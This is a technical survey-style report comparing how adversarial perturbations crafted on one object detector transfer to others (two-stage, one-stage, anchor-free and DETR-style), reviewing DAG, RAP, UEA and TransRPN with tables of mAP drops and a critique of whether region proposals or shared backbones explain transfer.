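# How adversarial perturbations transfer between two-stage, one-stage and DETR-style object detectors

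## Detector designs and how transfer is measured

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "dog" or "car" and a confidence score. Like other neural networks, detectors fail on adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the network return a wrong answer. A detector can miss an object, give it the wrong label, or draw a box where there is no object.

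An attacker normally needs a detector's weights to compute such an alteration, or perturbation, but outsiders seldom have them. They can still craft the perturbation on another detector and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the detector they can't access. The detector used to craft the perturbation is the source, and the one it is tested on is the target (many papers call them the "surrogate" and the "victim"). When the two are the same detector, the attack is white-box.

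Almost every modern detector has a backbone, which turns the image into feature maps, and a head, which turns the feature maps into boxes and labels. A feature map is a coarse grid over the image, with a long list of numbers at each position. Engineers usually make a backbone by training an image classifier to name the main object in ImageNet photographs, then replacing its last layers with a detection head. Detectors with the same kind of head form a family. It is an open question whether the transfer of perturbations between families depends more on the head or on the backbone, input resolution and training recipe.

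### One photograph through four designs

In each detector design, an attacker has to choose which scores to change. The gradient of a score with respect to the image gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises that score. Any score that the network computes from the pixels in smooth steps has a usable gradient. Sorting and discarding boxes are not smooth steps, so no useful gradient passes through them.

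*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) splits detection into two stages that share one backbone. It rescales every image to a shorter side of 600 pixels, which this photograph already has. The backbone produces a feature map with one position for every 16 pixels in each direction, or roughly 60 by 40 positions. A small network, the region proposal network (RPN), slides over this map. At each position it uses nine anchors, which are predefined boxes in three sizes and three shapes. For each anchor it outputs an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains an object of any class, and four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor to fit the object.

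That makes about 20,000 scored boxes, most of them useless or redundant. In the RPN, non-maximum suppression (NMS) discards any box whose intersection over union (IoU) with a higher-scoring box exceeds 0.7. IoU measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. About 2,000 proposals remain, and the top 300 go forward at test time. For each of these, a pooling step reduces the features under the box to a fixed size, and a second-stage classifier scores every class and adjusts the box again.

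An attacker can therefore target two sets of scores: the objectness of some 20,000 anchors and the class scores of 300 proposals. Both gradients run back through the same backbone. The positions of the proposals also depend on the image, but the joint training that Ren and colleagues describe ignores this dependence and treats the proposals as fixed boxes. An attack that reuses such code ignores it too, so it lowers the class scores of the current proposals even though the altered image may produce different ones.

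Scrambling the objectness scores alone would probably do more damage when a detector keeps few proposals than when it keeps many. In an ablation, Ren and colleagues drew proposals at random instead of ranking them by score. With 1,000 proposals, accuracy on a standard test set fell only from 56.3% to 55.8%, but with 100 it fell from 55.1% to 44.6%.

*SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) dropped the proposal stage. SSD resizes the image to 300×300 pixels (512×512 in a larger version) and runs it through a VGG-16 backbone with extra layers on top, which produce six feature maps of decreasing size. Each position on these maps has four or six anchors, for a total of 8,732 in the 300×300 version. In a single pass, the network predicts four box offsets and a score for each class, including "background", for every anchor. NMS then removes duplicate detections. During training, every anchor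 whose overlap (IoU) with a dog's labelled box exceeds 0.5 is trained to detect that dog, so several neighbouring anchors detect the same dog. Because SSD has no separate objectness score, an attacker hides the dog by raising the background score of each of those anchors.

YOLOv3 (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) introduces the Darknet-53 backbone and predicts boxes at three scales, with three anchors per position. A 608×608 input produces 22,743 boxes. Each box has four offsets, an objectness score and independent scores for the 80 classes in COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes. Training assigns one anchor to each object and ignores any other anchor that overlaps the object by more than 0.5. Objectness is a convenient target for an attacker because lowering that one score suppresses a box for all 80 classes.

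*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) argues that the many scores this kind of head exposes make it harder to attack. Hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes may overlap one object, and NMS keeps the best of them. If a perturbation suppresses that box, NMS keeps the next-best one. To erase the object, the attacker must suppress every overlapping candidate at once, in a single image.

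Anchor-free detectors such as FCOS and YOLOX keep the dense grid but do without predefined boxes. In *FCOS* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2019), each position of a feature map predicts an object directly, much as a segmentation network labels every pixel. FCOS uses five feature maps, with positions spaced 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 pixels apart, the finest for small objects and the coarsest for large ones (*LipSSD*, 2026). Two short stacks of layers process each map. One outputs class scores, and the other outputs the box and a "centre-ness" score, which estimates how close the position is to the middle of an object. FCOS multiplies the class score by the centre-ness score before NMS, so an attacker can reduce the product by lowering either. If FCOS enlarges a photograph to a height of 800 pixels, a common setting, it makes about 22,000 predictions.

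*YOLOX* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) rebuilds YOLOv3 as an anchor-free detector. It cuts the predictions per position from three to one, which leaves 8,400 boxes at 640×640, and keeps an objectness score. Dropping the anchors added 0.9 points of accuracy. Heavier data augmentation added 2.4, and two changes to the rule that decides which positions learn from which object added 2.1 and 2.3. Comparing YOLOv3 with YOLOX therefore means comparing two training recipes as well as heads with and without anchors.

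DETR, introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), replaced the dense grid of predictions with a short list. A conventional backbone reduces the image to a map with one position for every 32 pixels in each direction, or about 1,000 positions if the image is 800 pixels high. A transformer encoder then uses self-attention to update each position with information from all the others. The decoder starts from a fixed set of 100 object queries, which are vectors learned in training. The queries exchange information with each other and draw on the encoder's output, and each produces either one box with a class label or "no object".

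What keeps two queries from both reporting the dog is the training. DETR pads the list of true objects (dog, car) with "no object" until it is as long as the list of predictions. An optimisation procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, then looks for the one-to-one pairing σ with the lowest total cost:

$$\hat{\sigma} = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}\left(y_i, \hat{y}_{\sigma(i)}\right)$$

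Here y_i is the i-th true object and ŷ_σ(i) is the prediction paired with it. The cost is low when the prediction gives the right class a high probability and its box fits the object. One query is paired with the dog, another with the car, and the loss trains the other 98 to predict "no object". A second query that predicts the same dog counts as an error, so the network learns to avoid duplicates and DETR needs no NMS. *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) attributes this ability to self-attention among the queries. The decoder also works without one-to-one pairing. *NMS Strikes Back* (2022) trained DETR-style detectors with a simple overlap-based assignment instead, and they became more accurate and trained faster.

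The attacker's gradient in DETR passes back through 100 sets of class scores and 100 boxes, then through the decoder and encoder to the backbone. During training, DETR also makes a full set of predictions after each decoder layer, which an attacker can use as well. The attention layers allow the gradient from a single query's prediction to reach pixels anywhere in the image. DETR's training loss pairs predictions with labelled objects. This pairing is a discrete choice with no gradient, so an attack on the loss has to recompute it as the image changes or hold it fixed.

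Some surveys count DETR among the anchor-free one-stage detectors because it has neither anchors nor proposals. In this report, DETR is a separate family, and "anchor-free" means detectors such as FCOS and YOLOX.

### From gradient to perturbation

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise that loss. A detector's loss usually has classification and localisation terms, and some designs add an objectness term. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack as a search for the perturbation that maximises this loss within a permitted set. The most common set is defined by an L∞ budget ε, the largest change allowed to any single pixel value.

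The usual way to search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which many of the attacks use that Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*. It repeats one step:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_t, y)\right)\right)$$

In this formula, x_t is the image after t steps, y is the true boxes and labels, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The update uses only the gradient's sign, so each pixel value goes up or down by the same amount, α. The projection Π_ε then limits each value's total change from the original image to at most ε. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel that starts at 120 can reach 128 in four steps. A fifth step in the same direction takes it to 130, and the projection returns it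 to 128.

Attacks differ mainly in what they substitute for L. Most of those in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues target the class scores. Others lower objectness to hide objects, distort the boxes, degrade the RPN's proposals, or produce many boxes that overlap too little for NMS to remove. The last two depend on the RPN and NMS respectively, which some target detectors lack. Patch attacks also use gradients, but they have no ε limit and can change pixels by any amount within a small visible area.

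### What the measures measure

Average precision (AP) is the standard score for one class. To compute it for dogs, an evaluator sorts all the predicted "dog" boxes in the test set from most to least confident. A box is correct if its IoU with a real dog exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. At each point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real dogs found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average AP over all classes.

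Papers define AP and mAP differently. Winter and colleagues compute mAP at an IoU of 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues use "AP" for the average over classes at one threshold and "mAP" for the average over several thresholds. The COCO benchmark averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which rewards tightly fitting boxes. The choice of metric can change how detectors compare even without an attack. In Redmon and Farhadi's compiled figures, YOLOv3 scores 57.9 at the 0.5 threshold, close to the 59.1 of RetinaNet, another one-stage detector with anchors, but on the COCO average it scores 33.0 to RetinaNet's 39.1. Similarly, a perturbation that only shifts boxes slightly sideways does little damage to the score at 0.5 but a lot to the COCO average.

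Within a class, AP depends on the order of the boxes' confidence scores, not their values, a property Redmon and Farhadi criticize at some length. A perturbation could halve every score without changing AP, as long as the boxes stay on the list. A camera system that ignores boxes below a fixed confidence might then miss every dog, and a success rate at a fixed threshold would register that loss. Success rates are also easier to interpret, which is why tests of physical attacks often use them, but researchers have to pick the threshold by hand, so Wu and colleagues report AP as well. Success rates are hard to compare across papers because each paper uses its own threshold and definition of success.

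Two derived measures describe transfer. The relative drop is the share of a detector's clean AP or mAP that the perturbation removes:

$$\text{relative drop} = 1 - \frac{\text{AP}_{\text{attacked}}}{\text{AP}_{\text{clean}}}$$

The transfer rate divides the AP lost by the target by the AP lost by the source. The two can tell quite different stories about the same experiment. In this invented example an attacker crafts a perturbation on one source and tests it on two targets:

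| Detector | Clean AP | Attacked AP | AP lost | Relative drop | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 40 | 10 | 30 | 75% | n/a |
| Target A | 50 | 35 | 15 | 30% | 50% |
| Target B | 20 | 5 | 15 | 75% | 50% |

The transfer rate to target A is 50%. Target A's accuracy falls by 30% in relative terms and the source's by 75%, so the ratio of relative drops is 40%. Target B has the same transfer rate as A, but its accuracy falls by 75%, the same relative drop as the source.

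The transfer rate is also misleading when attacks are very weak or very strong. If a weak attack lowers the source's score from 40 to 38 and target A's from 50 to 49, the rate is again 50%, even though both detectors are barely affected. If a very strong attack lowers the source to zero and target A to 20, the source has lost 40 and the target 30, so the rate is 75%. Strengthening the attack further can only raise the rate, because the source's score cannot fall below zero.

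Relative drop is the more useful common unit. It needs only the target's clean and attacked scores, which most papers print, and it accounts for a strong detector having more points to lose. However, it doesn't show how much the attack hurt the source. If the target has a relative drop of 10%, little of the attack's effect transferred if the source's score collapsed, but most of it did if the source lost 12%.

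### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Detectors in their usual published forms differ in much more than the head:

| Detector | Backbone | Pretraining | Input size (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (2015) | VGG-16 | ImageNet | shorter side 600 |
| SSD | VGG-16 | ImageNet | 300×300 or 512×512 |
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | ImageNet | 320×320 to 608×608 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | shorter side 800 |
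| YOLOX | Darknet-53 or CSPNet | none | 640×640 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | shorter side 480 to 800 |

**Backbone and pretraining** are the obvious things to match, and this is easy for some pairs of detectors. Liu and colleagues compared SSD with a Faster R-CNN that started from the same pretrained VGG-16, and Carion and colleagues compared DETR with a Faster R-CNN on ResNet-50. Matching backbones by name is not enough because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, software libraries provide different weights for the same architecture and sometimes update them.

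**Input resolution** affects measured transfer because perturbations often consist of fine detail, which resizing can remove. When SSD shrinks the 1000×600 photograph to 300×300, each new pixel blends a block of more than three by two old ones, so a +8 change next to a −8 change largely cancels out. A target may then look robust only because resizing weakened the perturbation. Results also depend on whether the attacker perturbs the original photograph or the resized copy inside the source detector.

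Attack strength is hard to match because attacks define ε differently. Winter and colleagues checked three recent attacks and found that EBAD treats ε as a strict limit on the finished image, while CAA applies it to each step, so the total change can exceed ε. OSFD produced changes of up to 7 with ε set to 5. The number of steps and any access to the target also matter. Some attacks query a detector repeatedly and refine the image according to its response, which is more than transfer if that detector is also the target.

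The source and target detectors should be trained on the same data. Two detectors trained on COCO may learn to rely on the same patterns, regardless of how their heads are designed. Winter and colleagues train all their detectors on COCO and test them on PASCAL VOC, an older dataset whose classes also occur in COCO.

The last requirement is a same-family baseline. If a perturbation from YOLOv3 lowers Faster R-CNN's AP by 20%, we can't tell whether the change of family reduced the damage until we know how the same perturbation affects another YOLOv3. Wu and colleagues built this baseline by retraining their detectors from scratch, which gives copies with the same design and different weights. A second control is random noise of the same size, which Nguyen and colleagues include because even unoptimised noise may slightly reduce any detector's accuracy.

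### Three explanations and a rival

The first candidate explanation is **region proposals**. In Faster R-CNN, the RPN decides which parts of the image the classifier receives, and an attacker who works on SSD or YOLOv3 has no RPN to optimize against. If this filtering protects Faster R-CNN, a perturbation made on SSD should reduce its accuracy less than that of another one-stage detector with the same backbone. Perturbations aimed at the RPN should transfer to other two-stage detectors and have little effect on detectors without an RPN. They should also weaken as the number of proposals grows, given how well the second stage performed with 1,000 random ones. However, the RPN is itself a dense head with anchors, with two classes instead of 80, which weakens this explanation. A perturbation that suppresses every SSD anchor over the dog could well suppress the RPN's anchors too.

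SSD, YOLOv3, FCOS, YOLOX and the RPN all use **dense prediction heads**, which score thousands of overlapping candidates on a grid. If suppressing all of these candidates at once is much the same problem on each detector, attacks should transfer well among them, with or without anchors, and less well to DETR. The redundancy of dense candidates could also work as a defence. In that case, SSD and YOLOX, which train several candidates to report each object, should resist attacks better than YOLOv3, which trains one.

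**Set-based decoding** puts the dividing line in the same place for a different reason. DETR's queries combine evidence from the whole image and interact to determine which one outputs each object, so a perturbation tuned to local grid predictions may not make DETR miss the object. If this explanation is right, DETR should resist perturbations crafted on every other family, even when they share a ResNet-50 backbone. Perturbations crafted on DETR should also work better on other DETR-style detectors than elsewhere. The overlap-based training in *NMS Strikes Back* could help isolate the cause because it keeps DETR's decoder but removes the one-to-one pairing. A detector trained this way should keep the resistance if attention is the cause and lose it if the pairing is.

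An alternative explanation for transfer is a shared backbone. In every design, the attack's gradient passes through the backbone, whichever score it started from. If the perturbation works mainly by corrupting the feature maps, any head that takes similar maps as input will also fail. The attack should then transfer across detector families to targets that share the source's backbone, but have little effect on a target with the same head and a different backbone.

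Fine-tuning complicates this because it adapts each backbone to its detector's head. The adaptation is often partial. Ren and colleagues kept the first layers of VGG-16 fixed at their ImageNet weights, and Carion and colleagues trained DETR's backbone at a tenth of the transformer's learning rate. Such detectors probably still share some features. Ge and colleagues, however, trained YOLOX from scratch. If perturbations transfer through shared pretrained features, the Darknet-53 version of YOLOX should resist perturbations from YOLOv3 better than a second pretrained YOLOv3 does, even though YOLOv3's backbone is also called Darknet-53.

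Two swaps would separate the rival explanation from the other three. The first keeps ResNet-50 and replaces Faster R-CNN's head with DETR's. The relative drop should change a good deal if heads matter and barely change if backbones matter. The second keeps Faster R-CNN's head and replaces ResNet-50 with Swin, a backbone built from transformer layers. Here the drop should barely change if heads matter and change a good deal if backbones matter. Both swaps must hold the resolution and training recipe fixed, which is difficult with off-the-shelf models because newer detectors tend to change the head, backbone and recipe together.

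## Attacks on region proposals: Dense Adversary Generation and its successors

If region proposals explain why some detectors resist transferred perturbations, a perturbation aimed at the RPN should damage other two-stage detectors and do little to SSD or YOLO. Four early attacks from 2017 to 2021 (DAG, RAP, UEA and TransRPN) help test this prediction because all were crafted on Faster R-CNN or its RPN. None of the four papers includes an anchor-free or DETR-style target. Nguyen and colleagues also left DAG, RAP and UEA out of their own tests; their reasons for excluding attacks included outdated code and poorly specified set-ups.

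### Dense Adversary Generation

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang et al., 2017) introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which tries to make Faster R-CNN misclassify every proposal that covers an object. DAG attacks the class scores in the second stage and uses the region proposal network (RPN) only to supply the boxes.

DAG keeps a proposal if it overlaps a real object with an IoU above 0.1 and the detector gives that object's class a confidence above 0.1. Each of these proposals gets a wrong label. Xie and colleagues shuffle the list of classes at random for each image, so in one photograph all the dog proposals might get "sofa" and all the car proposals "bird". The loss is a sum over the proposals:

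$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[f_{l_n}(X, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(X, t_n)\right]$$

Here t_n is the n-th proposal on image X, l_n is its true class, l'_n is the wrong class, and f is a class score before the network converts it to a probability. Lowering L pushes the true class's score down and the wrong class's score up on all proposals at once.

At each step, DAG finds the proposals that the detector still classifies correctly, which Xie and colleagues call the active set. It sums the gradients for those proposals only, scales the result so that the largest pixel change is 0.5, and adds it to the image. A proposal leaves the set once its true class no longer has the highest score, so later steps take less computation. DAG stops when the set is empty or after 150 steps, and it averaged 47 steps on one detector and 41 on another. It has no L∞ budget, but its perturbations stay faint because the steps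 are small and it stops early.

The RPN may return different boxes for the altered image, so Xie and colleagues raised its NMS threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 while crafting the perturbation. This increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image, so almost any box that the RPN might return later is only a few pixels away from one that DAG has already attacked. The attack grew stronger as the threshold rose.

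### How far DAG transfers

Xie and colleagues crafted perturbations on four versions of Faster R-CNN. Two had a ZF backbone (an early, small classification network) and two had VGG-16. For each backbone, one version learned from PASCAL VOC 2007 and the other from VOC 2007 and 2012 together. The targets also included R-FCN, another two-stage detector with an RPN, on two ResNet backbones. The table gives mAP on the VOC 2007 test set, with the relative drop in brackets:

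| Perturbation from | ZF, 2007 | ZF, 2007+12 | VGG-16, 2007 | VGG-16, 2007+12 | R-FCN, ResNet-50 | R-FCN, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.70 | 61.07 | 69.14 | 72.07 | 76.40 | 78.06 |
| ZF, 2007 | 3.61 (94%) | 22.15 (64%) | 66.01 (5%) | 69.47 (4%) | 74.01 (3%) | 75.87 (3%) |
| ZF, 2007+12 | 13.14 (78%) | 1.95 (97%) | 64.61 (7%) | 68.17 (5%) | 72.29 (5%) | 74.68 (4%) |
| VGG-16, 2007 | 56.41 (4%) | 59.31 (3%) | 5.92 (91%) | 48.05 (33%) | 72.84 (5%) | 74.79 (4%) |
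| VGG-16, 2007+12 | 56.09 (4%) | 58.58 (4%) | 31.84 (54%) | 3.36 (95%) | 70.55 (8%) | 72.78 (7%) |
| Sum of the two 2007+12 perturbations | 13.15 (78%) | 2.13 (97%) | 28.92 (58%) | 4.28 (94%) | 63.93 (16%) | 67.25 (14%) |
| The same sum, permuted | 58.51 (0%) | 61.09 (0%) | 68.68 (1%) | 71.78 (0%) | 76.23 (0%) | 77.71 (0%) |

The target loses 33% to 78% of its mAP when only the training data changes, but a single perturbation removes at most 8% when the backbone changes. The larger training set contains the smaller one, so shared photographs might account for some of the transfer. When Xie and colleagues trained two ZF detectors on separate images, perturbations still removed 55% of mAP in one direction and 48% in the other.

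DAG fails to transfer between backbones even though all six detectors have an RPN and a second-stage classifier. If it also fails on SSD, SSD's lack of an RPN can't be the whole reason. In *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later found the same limit for segmentation networks, where DAG transferred well only between copies of one network trained on different data.

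The permuted row controls for the size of the perturbation. Xie and colleagues randomly shuffled the perturbation's rows and columns, which keeps every pixel change but destroys the pattern, and averaged the results over three shuffles. Accuracy barely dropped, so the damage comes from the spatial pattern, and a comparable amount of noise would not cause it.

Adding together perturbations generated on two backbones produces an attack that works on both, and it also helps against R-FCN, whose backbones are neither ZF nor VGG-16. On the ResNet-50 version of R-FCN, the two perturbations lower accuracy by 4.1 and 5.9 points individually and by 12.5 points when summed. Xie and colleagues infer that different networks yield roughly orthogonal perturbations, which barely interfere with each other. However, the sum is also larger than either perturbation. The permuted control shows that size alone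 has no effect, but a single perturbation scaled up to the same size might have worked as well, and the paper doesn't report that comparison.

Transfer between tasks gives clearer evidence about the roles of heads and backbones. In these tests, sharing a VGG-16 backbone helped transfer more than sharing the whole two-stage design. Xie and colleagues ran DAG on FCN, a segmentation network that has no RPN or boxes, using pixels instead of proposals as targets. On a set of 687 images, a perturbation from FCN with VGG-16 lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 from 68.88 to 56.33, a relative drop of 18%. A perturbation from Faster R-CNN with ZF, which has the same head as the target, lowered it only to 66.63, or 3%. In the opposite direction, a perturbation from Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 lowered the accuracy of the VGG-16 segmentation network by 22%.

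### Attacking the RPN's own outputs

*Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) introduces RAP, an attack on the RPN itself. They reasoned that most two-stage detectors use one of a few standard RPNs, so an attack that breaks the RPN should harm all of them, whatever happens in the second stage.

RAP targets the proposals that overlap a real object and have an objectness score above 0.4. One part of its loss lowers their objectness, so that the RPN stops ranking them as objects. The other part pulls their box offsets towards a fixed value, which Li and colleagues set to 100,000, so that any proposal that survives has the wrong position or shape. Because this part is a squared error, its gradient grows with the distance from that value, so it probably determines the direction of almost every step. RAP runs for up to 210 steps and stops earlier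 if the distortion exceeds what is usual in compressed photographs.

The tests used 3,000 COCO images and counted a box as correct at an IoU of 0.5. RAP lowered the score of the detector that supplied the RPN by 73% to 91% in relative terms, but it transferred poorly to other detectors. A perturbation from the VGG-16 RPN lowered Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 from 59.2 to 5.1, but Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 only from 59.5 to 47.9 (19%) and R-FCN from 60.1 to 54.5 (9%). Across all pairs of different Faster R-CNN backbones, the drop ranged from 4% to 26%. The sum of perturbations from five RPNs, at half strength, lowered R-FCN to 47.0 (22%). Random noise lowered scores by less than a point.

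Li and colleagues present RAP as a universal attack on proposal-based detectors, but their results only weakly support that claim. Every detector they tested has an RPN, yet an attack that breaks one RPN leaves the others largely working. They didn't test SSD or YOLO. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists two other attacks on the proposal stage, G-UAP and CAP, again only for two-stage detectors.

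### Moving the attack to the feature maps

*Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (Wei, Liang and colleagues, 2018) introduces Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA), a method designed to fool Faster R-CNN and SSD with the same image. UEA trains a generator network to turn a clean image into an adversarial one in a single pass. This takes about 0.01 seconds per image, compared with 9.3 seconds for DAG.

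The generator learns from DAG's class loss, from terms that keep the altered image close to the original, and from a new loss on the backbone:

$$L_{\text{feature}} = \sum_{m}\left\| A_m \circ (X_m - R_m) \right\|_2$$

X_m is the feature map at layer m, R_m is a fixed random map of the same size, and ∘ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. Minimising the loss moves the features towards random values. The weight A_m is high where many high-scoring proposals overlap, so the loss concentrates on objects. UEA therefore uses the RPN to decide where to disturb the features, but the features it disturbs are in two middle layers of VGG-16.

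Wei and colleagues trained the generator on Faster R-CNN and tested it on the VOC 2007 test set, with VGG-16 in both detectors:

| Attack | Faster R-CNN mAP | Relative drop | SSD300 mAP | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | n/a | 0.68 | n/a |
| DAG | 0.05 | 93% | 0.64 | 6% |
| UEA | 0.05 | 93% | 0.20 | 71% |

An ablation links this difference to the feature loss. With only the class loss, the generator still defeated Faster R-CNN but had limited effect on SSD300. Adding the feature loss changed little on Faster R-CNN but made the attack much more effective against SSD300.

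Resizing alone could account for DAG's weak 6% result on SSD300, which Wei and colleagues attribute to SSD having no proposals to attack. The result looks like good evidence for their explanation because Faster R-CNN and SSD300 share VGG-16 and differ in their heads, but SSD300 also shrinks its input. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that a DAG perturbation crafted on Faster R-CNN at 600×600 pixels removed only 4% of the same detector's mAP at 300×300.

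UEA may transfer well partly because its perturbation is much larger. In the same re-measurement, which covered YOLOv3 and SSD, UEA transferred far better than DAG or RAP, but its largest pixel change was 0.343 of the full range, compared with 0.024 for DAG.

### TransRPN

*TransRPN* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2021) shares some authors with RAP. It starts from the observation that an RPN scores anchors in a single pass, much as SSD and YOLO do. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, Li, Bian and colleagues (2018) had already grouped RPNs and one-stage detectors under the name "single shot module" and attacked both with the same loss. However, they made each perturbation with full access to the detector under attack, so their results don't show transfer. *TransRPN* claims that perturbations made on an RPN transfer to SSD and YOLO.

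It drops RAP's two losses. Instead, it compares three feature maps of the clean image, f_i, with those of the altered image, f'_i, and minimises their average cosine similarity:

$$L_f = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{f_i^{\top} f'_i}{\|f_i\|\,\|f'_i\|}$$

The attack takes at most 20 steps within an L∞ budget of 15 on the 0–255 scale. It needs neither labels nor proposals.

The tests used 1,000 COCO images and nine detectors. Li and colleagues also ran the attack with the older losses in place of the feature loss, under otherwise equal settings. This is the most direct test of the proposal explanation in the early papers, because the source, budget and targets stay fixed and only the point of attack moves. The table shows the mAP at an IoU of 0.5, with the relative drop in brackets, for an objectness loss and for the feature loss on two RPNs:

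| Target | Clean | Random noise | Objectness, VGG-16 RPN | Features, VGG-16 RPN | Objectness, ResNet-50 RPN | Features, ResNet-50 RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 0.47 | 0.45 (4%) | 0.02 (96%) | 0.00 (100%) | 0.40 (15%) | 0.06 (87%) |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 0.58 | 0.55 (5%) | 0.36 (38%) | 0.02 (97%) | 0.05 (91%) | 0.00 (100%) |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 0.62 | 0.60 (3%) | 0.42 (32%) | 0.03 (95%) | 0.46 (26%) | 0.02 (97%) |
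| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-152 | 0.63 | 0.61 (3%) | 0.43 (32%) | 0.04 (94%) | 0.49 (22%) | 0.03 (95%) |
| SSD, VGG-16 | 0.41 | 0.39 (5%) | 0.34 (17%) | 0.06 (85%) | 0.39 (5%) | 0.21 (49%) |
| SSD, ResNet-50 | 0.42 | 0.41 (2%) | 0.39 (7%) | 0.16 (62%) | 0.41 (2%) | 0.31 (26%) |
| SSD, MobileNet | 0.34 | 0.33 (3%) | 0.31 (9%) | 0.11 (68%) | 0.33 (3%) | 0.23 (32%) |
| YOLOv2, MobileNet | 0.37 | 0.35 (5%) | 0.32 (14%) | 0.04 (89%) | 0.35 (5%) | 0.16 (57%) |
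| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 0.40 | 0.38 (5%) | 0.34 (15%) | 0.05 (88%) | 0.38 (5%) | 0.17 (58%) |

With the VGG-16 source, the loss on box offsets gave results between these two, lowering the scores of the other Faster R-CNNs by 49% to 62% and those of SSD and YOLO by 14% to 33%.

### Do the gains come from the RPN?

The objectness columns fit the proposal explanation fairly well, since attacks on the RPN's outputs seem to transfer mostly to other two-stage detectors. An objectness attack crafted on the ResNet-50 RPN removes 15% to 26% of the mAP of the other Faster R-CNNs. On SSD and YOLO, it lowers mAP by the same amount as random noise, to the two decimals that Li and colleagues report.

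The feature columns show that this confinement depends on the loss. With the same VGG-16 source and the same budget, the drop on YOLOv3 goes from 15% to 88%. TransRPN attacks the last layers of the third, fourth and fifth convolutional blocks in VGG-16 and the first three residual blocks in the ResNets, all of which belong to the backbone. The loss doesn't use the RPN's own layers, so no gradient passes through them. Li and colleagues credit the RPN as a "common bottleneck" of detectors, but TransRPN takes from it only a backbone that has learned to detect objects.

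Adding the RPN's outputs back into the attack weakens it. With the ResNet-152 source, the feature loss alone lowers Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 from 0.58 to 0.02. Adding the objectness loss lowers it only to 0.29, even though this target has its own RPN. Li and colleagues suggest that losses on the final predictions overfit to the source RPN and divert part of the gradient. The result suggests that the RPN is not a weakness common to all these detectors. If it were, attacking it as well should have helped, at least against other two-stage targets.

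Attacks can transfer to SSD and YOLO without using an RPN. Li and colleagues compared TransRPN with DR, a 2020 attack that disturbs the features of an ordinary image classifier, on 224×224-pixel images. DR removed 58% to 67% of the SSD and YOLO detectors' mAP, and TransRPN removed 79% to 86%. But TransRPN also used a different loss and a backbone trained for detection, so the comparison can't isolate the RPN's effect. It lacks a control that applies TransRPN's feature loss to VGG-16 inside SSD, or to VGG-16 trained only on ImageNet. If those perturbations transferred equally well, the RPN would have contributed nothing.

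Proposals could play a slightly larger role in UEA, because they supply its attention weights and its class loss. Wei and colleagues didn't test the feature loss without the weights, so the contribution of the proposals is unknown. However, TransRPN nearly matched UEA in the same setting without using proposals. It lowered SSD300's mAP from 0.68 to 0.26 (a 62% drop), while UEA lowered it to 0.20.

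A shared backbone doesn't explain everything. The ResNet-50 features in the table remove 87% from Faster R-CNN with VGG-16, but only 26% from SSD with ResNet-50, so the attack does far more damage to the same family with a different backbone than to a different family with the same backbone. The choice of source backbone also matters here even when the target doesn't share it. VGG-16 is a better source than ResNet-50 against every SSD and YOLO target, including SSD with ResNet-50. Li and colleagues guess that ResNet's skip connections make its gradients less general.

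Input size may explain part of the gap between families. SSD normally shrinks COCO photographs, which blurs the perturbation, while Faster R-CNN usually enlarges them. In the comparison on 224×224 images, which SSD doesn't need to shrink, the score drop caused by perturbations from the VGG-16 source rose from 62% to 79% for SSD with ResNet-50 and from 68% to 86% for SSD with MobileNet. It didn't rise for SSD with VGG-16 or for YOLO. The pattern is suggestive at best, because clean scores on these small images were only around 0.2, so a change of 0.01 in a score shifts the drop by about five percentage points.

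All of these perturbations were also crafted on a two-stage detector and tested on a one-stage detector. An RPN could only filter out a perturbation if the attacker crafted it on SSD or YOLO and the target was Faster R-CNN. None of the four papers includes that test. DR comes closest, since its source has no RPN either. It removed 32% to 45% of the Faster R-CNN detectors' mAP and hurt the one-stage detectors more. The RPN may have protected Faster R-CNN, but Faster R-CNN probably also enlarged the 224-pixel images far more than SSD did, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

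## A five-detector comparison of YOLOv3, SSD and Faster R-CNN

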